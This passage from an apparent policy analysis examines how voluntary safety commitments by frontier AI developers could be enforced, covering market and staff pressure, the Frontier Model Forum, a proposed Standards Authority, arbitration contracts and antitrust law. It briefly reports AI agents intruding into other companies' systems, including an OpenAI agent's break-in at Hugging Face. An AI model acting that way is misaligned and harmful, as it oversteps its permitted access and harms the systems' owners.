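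The stakes are far higher for AI developers than they were in Nikiforakis's experiment. Participants took home £17.90 on average, while a frontier developer's decision about a safeguard can involve billions of dollars. A larger prize makes cheating more attractive, but it doesn't give rivals stronger sanctions. The experiment's rules guaranteed that each token spent on punishment would take three from the target. A developer that refuses to cooperate with a rival or cuts off the rival's access has no such guarantee, and it may lose more than the rival does.

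The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment lost money whenever they punished someone, so a fine was fairly good evidence that they believed the target deserved it. A rival developer may have another motive, because it can profit from an accusation by winning over customers or researchers who leave the accused company.

Suppose that punishing a real breach is worth 10 points to a developer, because its rival behaves better afterwards, and that punishing an innocent rival is worth nothing. If the accuser loses 4 points by making an accusation, the accusation is worth making only when a breach is at least 40% likely. If the accuser instead gains 1 point from new business, the accusation is worth making even when there was almost certainly no breach. Observers who know this will discount the developer's accusations, even the true ones.

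Self-interest can also help enforcement. Competitors understand the technology and have a reason to scrutinize each other, and Ostrom's participants punished more when punishing was cheaper. A developer that gains from accusing a rival is less likely to leave the work to others. It is hard to preserve this incentive to look for violations while deterring false accusations. An accuser could voluntarily help with this by publishing its evidence, naming the clause it thinks the rival broke, and promising to publish a correction if it is wrong.

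Talking helped a great deal in the laboratory, and developers can already do it. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly. But Ostrom's groups learned their exact total after every round, so they knew at once whether someone had broken the agreement. Six companies that meet without such a figure can't tell whether the assurances they exchange are true.

The greatest difference between the experiments and an adjustment clause is the form of punishment. A laboratory fine takes money from the target but does not itself reduce anyone's contribution. A developer that invokes an adjustment clause punishes its rival by cutting its own contribution to safety. Participants in experiments without fines can also respond only by cutting their contributions. In Nikiforakis's sessions without fines, students contributed an average of 3.59 of their 20 tokens, and only 1.78 by the last round.

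In Han and colleagues' model, developers that offer the pledge retaliate in this way by cutting corners when a rival refuses it. The overall level of safety was similar in a version where these developers stayed safe whatever the rival did. If the same is true outside the model, a developer that lowers its safeguards in response to a rival gives up safety for very little deterrence.

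## Pressure from customers, investors, staff and the press

A rival that answers a breach by lowering its own safeguards gives up safety, but a customer who cancels a subscription doesn't. Customers, investors, employees and insurers can all make a breach expensive, and the press can tell them about it. For their disapproval to work as a sanction, five things have to happen:

1. The breach becomes known.
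2. People the developer depends on believe it.
3. They care enough to act.
4. They have an acceptable alternative, such as another supplier or employer.
5. The developer loses more than it gained from the breach.

Customer pressure weakens at each step between a breach and a customer leaving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach has a 50% chance of becoming known. Of the customers who hear about it, 60% believe it, 30% of the believers care enough to leave, and half of those can switch. The developer can then expect to lose 4.5% of its customers. If breaking the promise let it launch a model early and gain 5%, it would still come out ahead, even though most customers who heard about the breach would believe it. A real developer considering a breach would face the same sort of calculation.

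### How a breach becomes news

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face became known partly because the victim reported it. LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), relaying Reuters, dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI's staff found traces of their agent in system logs only on the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion and contacted the FBI. A skipped safety test that OpenAI had promised to run would have left no signs in another company's systems.

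Hugging Face, the victim of the cyberattack, also put public pressure on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called on OpenAI to release the agent's complete records and to put $100 million of computing resources into cyber defence, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. OpenAI confirmed that it had met him and promised a technical report, but the reply Shah quotes doesn't mention the $100 million.

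People are harder to convince of an accusation when the dispute is about wording. A customer who read about GPT-5.3-Codex would have found a watchdog and OpenAI disagreeing over what a framework required, with no ruling on who was right. Safety scorecards are easier to follow, but most of their grades aren't about broken commitments.

### Staff

Employees are the most likely to know about a breach and understand it. Amodei's "Race to the Top" argument relies heavily on them, because recruits tell rivals which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens through many separate decisions.

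Amodei has a stake in this account, since it justifies building frontier models at a company that warns about them. His evidence is that "many" of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. Even if he is right, this doesn't show that staff would leave over a broken promise. A company could adopt a practice while it was hiring and weaken it later, when its new employees would lose shares by leaving.

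Employees have badly hurt a developer at least once by leaving to start a competitor. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI researchers worried about safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and that Anthropic has since surpassed OpenAI. But they left over a general concern, and their departure added another company to the race to build AI.

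Recent resignations have done less damage. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. His reason for joining supports half of Amodei's argument. He resigned within the year, saying that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. David Robinson, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety team, also resigned. He told the AP, in the report carried by KSL, that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law".

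Moving to a rival would not resolve either man's complaint, because both complaints are about the whole industry. A safety researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has only a few possible employers, and in 2026 most of them had disclosed serious incidents. The open letter that OpenAI employees published in 2024 did even less direct harm to the company, since people can sign a letter and stay in their jobs.

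The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing should make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Employees waiting to receive or sell shares have a financial reason to stay and to avoid harming the company, but once they have sold, they can afford to quit.

A researcher would need to compare job applications, refused offers and departures before and after a breach became known to measure whether staff punish breaches. Neither Amodei's account nor the reports about Coxon and Robinson include these figures.

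### Customers

Customers could respond to a broken safety commitment by switching to another developer's model, as they already do quickly for better or cheaper ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. Open models handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13% in April.

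A few customers could put great pressure on a developer by leaving over safety. Two business customers supply about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) says they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 had no long-term contracts. But SpaceX also owns a competing developer, so people would question its motives if it left and cited safety.

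Customers can also press a developer to loosen its safety restrictions. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

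Anthropic lost business for keeping its limits, not for breaking a safety promise. It warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. The federal government is an unusual buyer with political aims of its own, but the dispute shows that a powerful customer may want fewer restrictions.

### Sales after the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its models on 30 July, and these may have driven customers away.

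Mowshowitz gives other explanations in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*: users disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and another Anthropic model had problems over data retention. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still $16.8 billion, about $5 billion more than in the previous quarter.

OpenAI's incident was more notorious, yet its sales growth reportedly sped up. In October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion and that it expected this to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. According to The Paypers, which relayed the report, OpenAI credited the launch of Astra and said price cuts on cheaper models had increased usage. OpenAI declined to comment.

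Both companies might still have grown faster without the incidents, and total revenue doesn't measure how many customers left or why. A better test would compare similar customers who did and didn't know about an incident, or track weekly cancellations before and after its disclosure.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is easier to interpret in one respect, because it involved a safety promise rather than an accident. In December 2025 a funding round valued the company at $300 billion, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). By September 2026 its last private valuation was $965 billion. Anthropic dropped the pledge between those dates. The change didn't stop investors from paying more, although the company's rapid growth could have hidden a modest effect.

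The financial cost of other scandals can be much clearer. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute and that its insurance didn't cover all of it. The authors in that case had a legal claim to settle, but a customer who feels let down by a safety promise usually has no comparable claim.

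### Investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to warning investors about risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety".

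Investors still bought Anthropic's shares. The company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November 2026, and the shares closed 17.1% above the offer price. Investors' estimates of its value had fallen from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.2 trillion, but The Paypers links the falls to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a drop in technology shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) likewise describes doubts about the industry's spending and debt.

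Investors have a financial reason to care about safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate issue for investors was what "model misbehavior" meant for the companies' ability to grow. This gives them reason to worry about accidents that bring lawsuits or delay products, but little reason to object to a broken promise that nobody notices.

Risk warnings may even soften the reaction to a later breach, since investors have already allowed for it in the price they paid. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. An investor who read that could hardly complain if Anthropic later refused to slow down alone. (The six-week training delay it announced a month after filing went further than this.)

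Shareholders who did object would have little power. A single share controlled jointly by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the founders could defeat a shareholder proposal to restore the pause pledge even if everyone else voted for it. Selling shares wouldn't take money out of the company either. Anthropic had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, so a lower share price would hurt it mainly when it next raised money or paid staff in shares.

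Anthropic's listing makes it easier to measure how investors react to a breach. Google's and Meta's share prices also reflect their advertising businesses, but Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from AI. When a breach becomes known, analysts can compare the change in Anthropic's share price that day with the change in the wider market. They would still have to separate investors' disapproval of the breach from their fear of lawsuits over it.

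Safety concerns may have delayed OpenAI's own stock market listing. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman had signalled the company wouldn't go ahead with it amid mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial motive, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received its competitors first.

Reputational sanctions are weaker when the public blames the whole industry for one company's conduct. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". If the public blamed all six of the Accord's signatories equally for one company's breach, the offender would bear only a sixth of the damage and lose no ground to its competitors. The five companies that kept their promises would bear the rest.

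### Insurers

An insurer would in theory have a financial reason to question a developer's safety claims. It could inspect the safeguards before offering cover, and raise the price or refuse to renew after a breach. It could also make cover conditional on the developer following its own safety framework, which would turn a voluntary commitment into a contractual term.

The insurance market isn't close to checking AI developers' safeguards. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Many insurers are preparing to exclude smaller AI losses too, which would leave them no reason to inspect safeguards. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states,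 though few have come into use so far, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

Some insurance policies written specifically for AI cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. These terms give businesses a reason to know what they are using. But they depend on how the business uses a model, and none of the conditions Bloomberg Law describes requires the model's developer to have kept its public promises.

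A lack of insurance can encourage caution, because a company that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them. This works only up to the value of the company, because a developer can't lose more than it owns. The threat of bankruptcy is no stronger for a disaster that costs ten times its assets than for one that costs twice its assets.

Anthropic also disclosed rising premiums for the insurance that protects its directors and officers from lawsuits. The increase could equally reflect safety worries, the size of the listing or other litigation.

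### Whether markets reward safety or speed

Amodei told Fortune in 2025 that safe AI sells because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. This is the best argument that markets reward safety, and Anthropic's record fits it. The company made caution part of its brand and used it to attract staff. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, and it then raised more in its listing than any company before it. Customers also have a reason to avoid an agent that ignores instructions, since it may be working on their systems.

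But Anthropic also had a very popular coding product, Claude Code, so its safety promises may have contributed little to its success. There is stronger numerical evidence that markets reward speed. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that held back new models for six months wouldn't lose all of that revenue, but it would be selling older models, which customers had been quick to replace.

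Anthropic's costs add to the pressure on it. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes the money however its business performs. In its prospectus, the company acknowledges that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

Some investors openly prefer speed. At an October event in San Francisco run by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, panellists praised the government's support for the industry, and founders and funders there expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits for AI defence and security companies. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticises Anthropic in its title, and notes that the slowdown the company proposed in June depended on its competitors verifiably slowing down too.

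Both arguments can be partly right, because "safety" covers several things. A bank that buys a coding agent will pay for one that doesn't delete its records, and it can tell when an agent does. It gains little from its supplier's promise to guard model weights or to pause at a danger threshold, and it can't check whether the supplier keeps either promise. Markets are therefore more likely to support promises that protect paying customers than promises that protect everybody else.

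## Industry bodies and contracts between developers

Developers could enforce safety commitments among themselves, even when customers have little reason to punish violations, through either an industry body with power over its members or a contract. They already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them plan another. No safety contract between rival frontier developers is publicly known.

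### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The nonprofit develops best practices, supports safety research and helps its members exchange information about dangers. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company, and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year, which is far less than METR has raised.

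The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, and show that its safety reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

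These conditions could be grounds for expelling a member that stopped meeting them. But neither the membership page nor the annual report describes a procedure for expelling a member or complaining about one. The Forum's bylaws may include an expulsion procedure, since associations usually need a way to end a membership. If the board handled a complaint, the accused company would hold one of the six seats, and its competitors and business partners would hold the other five. The conditions are also easy to keep meeting. A member that dropped a pledge to pause would still qualify as long as its reviews could delay a release.

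The members do have one formal agreement with each other, a voluntary one they signed in March 2025. Under it, they may share information about flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards), threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

The agreement limits how a recipient may use the shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and designing evaluations. Checking whether another member kept its promises is not among them. Suppose Meta shares a jailbreak that reveals that a safeguard it had promised doesn't work. Google may use the jailbreak to protect its own models, but the list doesn't permit Google to use it to accuse Meta of a breach.

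Such narrow terms have a good reason behind them. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. A member that expected rivals to use its disclosures against it would disclose less, and the others would learn about fewer flaws. But an industry body that wanted to enforce promises would then need another source of evidence.

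Outsiders know little about how well the sharing works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) described the details of the sharing's implementation and use as unclear. The following February, the Frontier Model Forum reported in an update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It did not identify the models or safeguards that had benefited.

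The Forum also leaves out Nvidia and xAI, two of the companies that most need to coordinate. Neither was among the members it listed in May, although the Accord's six signatories agreed in December 2026 to work through it. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new US body to test frontier models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and can discipline them. A federal agency supervises FINRA.

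Under the proposal described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the industry would provide most of the body's money, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

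The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day. Amodei had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, so he agreed with Hassabis about the direction but not about who should hold the authority.

The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, and for a while the body seemed likely to have government backing, but the plan stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

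OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

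As 李 relays the plan, the Authority would have four main tasks:

1. Support outside testing of models before release.
2. Write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
3. Spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made.
4. Certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing. It also had not decided who could join. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, although the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would set that threshold, so its three founders might have a large say in which of their competitors it covered.

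The group was also considering people to run the Authority. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although some people on the list had not yet been approached. Barnes would know the subject very well, but METR might want to be one of the auditors the Authority would certify.

No launch had been reported by early December 2026, and CNA did not mention the Authority in its account of the Accord meeting on 3 December. The founders' schedule runs into 2027, so this doesn't show that they have given up.

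### Whether the Authority would judge breaches

Most of the Authority's planned work concerns tests and standards. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. A body that only tested models would not be judging whether developers kept their commitments, because a model can pass every test while its developer breaks a promise about who may copy the weights.

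The third task comes closest to judging. If the Authority had existed in early 2025, it could have specified that a model counts as released once the public can use it, and set a deadline after release for publishing the safety report. Google would then have found it much harder to defend its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model experimental. But someone would still have had to apply the rule to Google, and the reported plan doesn't specify who would do so.

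Certifying auditors would give the Authority some indirect power, because it could withdraw the certificate of an auditor that approved controls without checking them. This would penalize the auditor, but the developer could hire another one.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six member companies | Frontier developers, at first voluntarily | Three founders; wider membership undecided |
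| Government's role | No seat on the board | Backing, and later a legal requirement to pass the tests | None planned |
| Does it test models? | No, but it supports research on tests | Yes | Undecided |
| Does it rule on broken promises? | No published procedure | None described | It would explain what promises require; no reported power to rule |
| Strongest sanction | None published | No release in the United States | Not set out |

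The plan lost its strongest sanction when it lost the government's support, because an industry body cannot by itself ban a model from the US market. A private Authority could publish its findings or expel a member, but a developer that didn't care about either could ignore the Authority.

Even a body with more power would need reliable access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, notes that companies currently grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. It also compares industry funding to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and recommends funding the writing of standards only with neutral money while the industry pays for shared testing equipment. This would reduce conflicts of interest over the standards, but a body that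 judged whether developers had kept their promises would also need access to internal records, which developers have more reason to withhold than a finished model.

### A contract among three developers

Developers could appoint an adjudicator without founding an institution. They would sign a contract that sends disputes to arbitration, a private hearing whose outcome US courts will normally enforce. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want to bind each other to protect the weights of their unreleased models. Their contract might have these terms:

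1. Duty: at each company, no more than 50 named people may have access to the weights, and two of them must approve every copy. The company keeps records of access for two years.
2. Inspector: the three companies jointly choose an inspector and share its costs. It visits each of them at least four times a year, without notice, to compare the records with the systems. It tells the other two only whether the company complied.
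3. Arbitration: a company that fails an inspection has 14 days to explain or fix the problem. If the inspector isn't satisfied, three arbitrators with no ties to the companies hear the case. They publish a decision within 60 days, leaving out trade secrets.
4. Deposit: each company places $100 million with a bank. If the arbitrators find a breach, the bank pays the offender's deposit to the other two.
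5. Exit: a company may leave after six months' public notice. The duty continues during those months, and the bank holds the deposit for another year in case the inspector discovers an earlier breach.

This arrangement would solve several of the problems with voluntary commitments. An inspector can count 50 people but can't measure how "robust" a control is. No company chooses its own inspector, and the arbitrators' findings bind all three companies because they agreed to that in advance. The exit terms prevent a company from resigning and then immediately copying the weights freely.

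The size of the deposit is harder to set. Contract damages normally compensate the other parties for what they lost, and B and C lose very little if too many people at A can copy A's weights. If a thief then uses A's model in an attack, most of the harm falls on people who never signed the contract. Fixing a sum in advance spares B and C from proving their losses, but US courts generally regard a sum out of proportion to the expected or actual loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

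Suppose, again with invented numbers, that looser access would save A $40 million a year in research time and that the inspector has a 50% chance of catching A within the year. The deposit then has to be at least $80 million to deter A, so that A would expect to forfeit at least the $40 million it saves. But if B and C could expect to lose only $5 million between them, A could argue that nearly all of the $100 million is a penalty. With a deposit of $5 million, A would expect to forfeit $2.5 million and still be $37.5 million ahead.

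Arbitration reduces this risk, since courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision merely because it contains a legal mistake, but A could still make the argument to the arbitrators. The contract might do better to rely on an order that A cut its list back to 50 people, because that would restore the safeguard and A couldn't challenge it as a penalty.

The contract does not bind a fourth developer, D, that never signs. If D's looser rules help it work faster, it gains an advantage while the three signatories remain restricted. They would probably want a right to leave if D pulled ahead, which would work much like an adjustment clause. The risk of falling behind D is modest for a limit on access, which is fairly easy to keep, but would be much greater for a contract to delay training.

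As an outsider, the public can't enforce the contract either, unless the companies give it that right, which they have little reason to do. The companies can also change the contract if they all agree, so A, B and C could raise the limit from 50 people to 500. The deposit protects each company against cheating by the others, but it doesn't stop all three from weakening the promise together when it becomes inconvenient.

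Confidential information becomes a problem once a dispute begins. A's access list shows who works on its most important models, which would be very useful to B and C for recruiting. Normally, only the inspector sees the list. In arbitration, though, A may have to explain why particular people had access, and B and C can't challenge the explanation without seeing the names. The arbitrators could show the names only to outside lawyers and experts, but then B's and C's own engineers, who would be best at spotting a false explanation, couldn't read it.

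The inspector would also need strong protection against espionage. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Spies would also target an inspector with a list of everyone who can copy the weights at three companies.

### What competition law allows

Developers A, B and C agreed only on who may copy a file. If they also agreed to slow their training, or to stop dealing with a company that broke its commitments, the contract might be illegal, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

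Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, whatever the reasons for them. They assess most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses. The section applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to stop supplying a rival is usually much safer legally than several that decide together.

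The Supreme Court considered a private enforcement system in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's members designed and made women's clothes, and they agreed not to supply shops that sold other manufacturers' cheaper copies. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, ran tribunals to decide whether a garment was a copy, and fined members who broke its rules. AI developers lack comparable inspections, tribunals and fines.

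The Court ruled against the Guild, objecting that it had set up "extra-judicial tribunals" to punish violations when punishing them was a matter for the law. The Guild argued that copying was wrong and harmful, but the Court held that this would not justify the boycott even if copying were unlawful. If the leading AI developers jointly cut off a company for poor safety practices, the company would probably cite this case.

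*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows how a government mandate can change the result. Harold Silver, a Texas securities dealer who was not a member of the exchange, relied on private telephone lines to member firms. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines and refused to tell him why. The Court said this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, which could have justified the order, but the exchange lost because it had given Silver no notice, explanation or chance to respond.

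A standards body for AI would therefore be in a stronger legal position if Congress required it to discipline developers and if it held fair hearings. The Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no such mandate. By going ahead without the government, the companies gave up legal protection as well as a sanction.

Safety is not a complete defence either. The professional body in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) prohibited its members from competing on price. It argued that engineers who lowered their fees would do less careful work, making buildings and bridges dangerous. The Court rejected this argument. Under the rule of reason, defendants may show that an agreement improves competition, but may not argue that competition itself is bad for the public.

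This case is the hardest to reconcile with an agreed slowdown. Developers that all promised to delay their next models would be restricting what they offer customers, and their main justification, that racing makes AI unsafe, would be very close to the engineers' argument. A shared safety test is easier to defend because developers can still compete on everything else, including how quickly they pass it, and customers learn something useful from the result.

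The most recent of the four cases is also the most helpful to an industry body that wants to expel a member. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), about 100 office-supply retailers ran a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. The cooperative expelled one member without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, despite the lack of a hearing. It would have been automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that retailers needed in order to compete.

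Under that test, the Forum could probably suspend a member from its workshops without much legal risk. Withholding information about serious attacks from a company would be riskier if the company couldn't get it elsewhere. A joint decision to deny a developer Nvidia's chips would be far riskier, because many developers need those chips to compete. The sanctions most likely to hurt a frontier developer are therefore also the hardest for its rivals to defend in court.

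### Whether developers need an exemption

In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt by the companies to protect their lead.

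Amodei's side has a real legal concern. A developer can't be sure in advance how a court would treat an agreed slowdown, and triple damages make a wrong guess very expensive. Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect the developer. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity from officials' knowledge or tacit approval of their scheme. So the White House's instruction to three developers to work out standards among themselves did not make whatever they agreed legal.

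Opponents reply that developers can already do most of what they say they want. Forum members exchange information about jailbreaks and threats under an agreement written to comply with competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A 2004 statute also shields standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government and have open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. But the statute doesn't protect the companies that take part, and a body controlled by three of them might not qualify.

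Some opponents also distrust the motive. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times reported that he agreed AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over who writes them. A safety standard can be used to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product, and the Supreme Court refused to exempt them from competition law.

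The leading developers have a commercial position to protect. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, told the publication that many people in the industry hold their safety views "very genuinely" but that these companies are commercially vulnerable. A rule that benefits the companies that asked for it can still be good for safety, so their motives don't settle whether it is justified.

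The case for an antitrust exemption is weak for sharing threat information, publishing common tests or hiring the same inspector. It is somewhat stronger for Musk's idea that competing developers should test each other's models before release, because this would give each company an early look at its competitors' products. It is strongest for joint slowdowns and joint punishment, where the precedents are most unfavorable, but a dominant group could also abuse these agreements most easily.

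Congress could limit that danger by giving an exemption an expiry date, restricting it to specific safety measures and requiring a government agency to approve each agreement. It could also make an exemption unnecessary by writing the slowdown into law, as Amodei has proposed with his waiting period. Developers would then be following a statute and would not need an agreement with their competitors.

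## What self-policing achieved in other industries

An industry body for AI could copy older examples. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear power companies, securities firms and advertisers in the United States have all policed themselves for decades, though their industry bodies have very different powers over companies that don't meet their standards.

| Scheme | Who detects a breach | Who judges it | Sanction | State power behind it | Measured result |
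|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals), in the 1990s | The company itself | The company; its trade association could expel it | Expulsion on paper, embarrassment in practice | None behind the codes | Members cut pollution no faster than non-members |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Visiting inspectors | The institute | A poor rating, which the insurer may see | A federal regulator can shut the plant | Credited with fewer risks, but hard to separate from regulation |
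| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Its own investigators, often after a complaint | A hearing panel, then an appeal body | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The law makes firms join, and a federal agency reviews rulings | No non-members to compare with |
| National Advertising Division (NAD) | Mostly competitors | Its staff, then an appeal panel | Publicity and referral to regulators | Federal and state consumer-protection agencies | A reported 97% of advertisers comply |

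### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, because most of the public didn't distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that people thought lacked self-control, couldn't be trusted or were inherently unsafe.

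The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required its roughly 180 member companies to adopt it. The programme's six codes prescribed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

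Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member of the association called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender, but never did so in the programme's first decade.

The main test of whether this worked comes from King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They used reports that federal law makes factories file on their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The comparison had four steps:

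1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.
3. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

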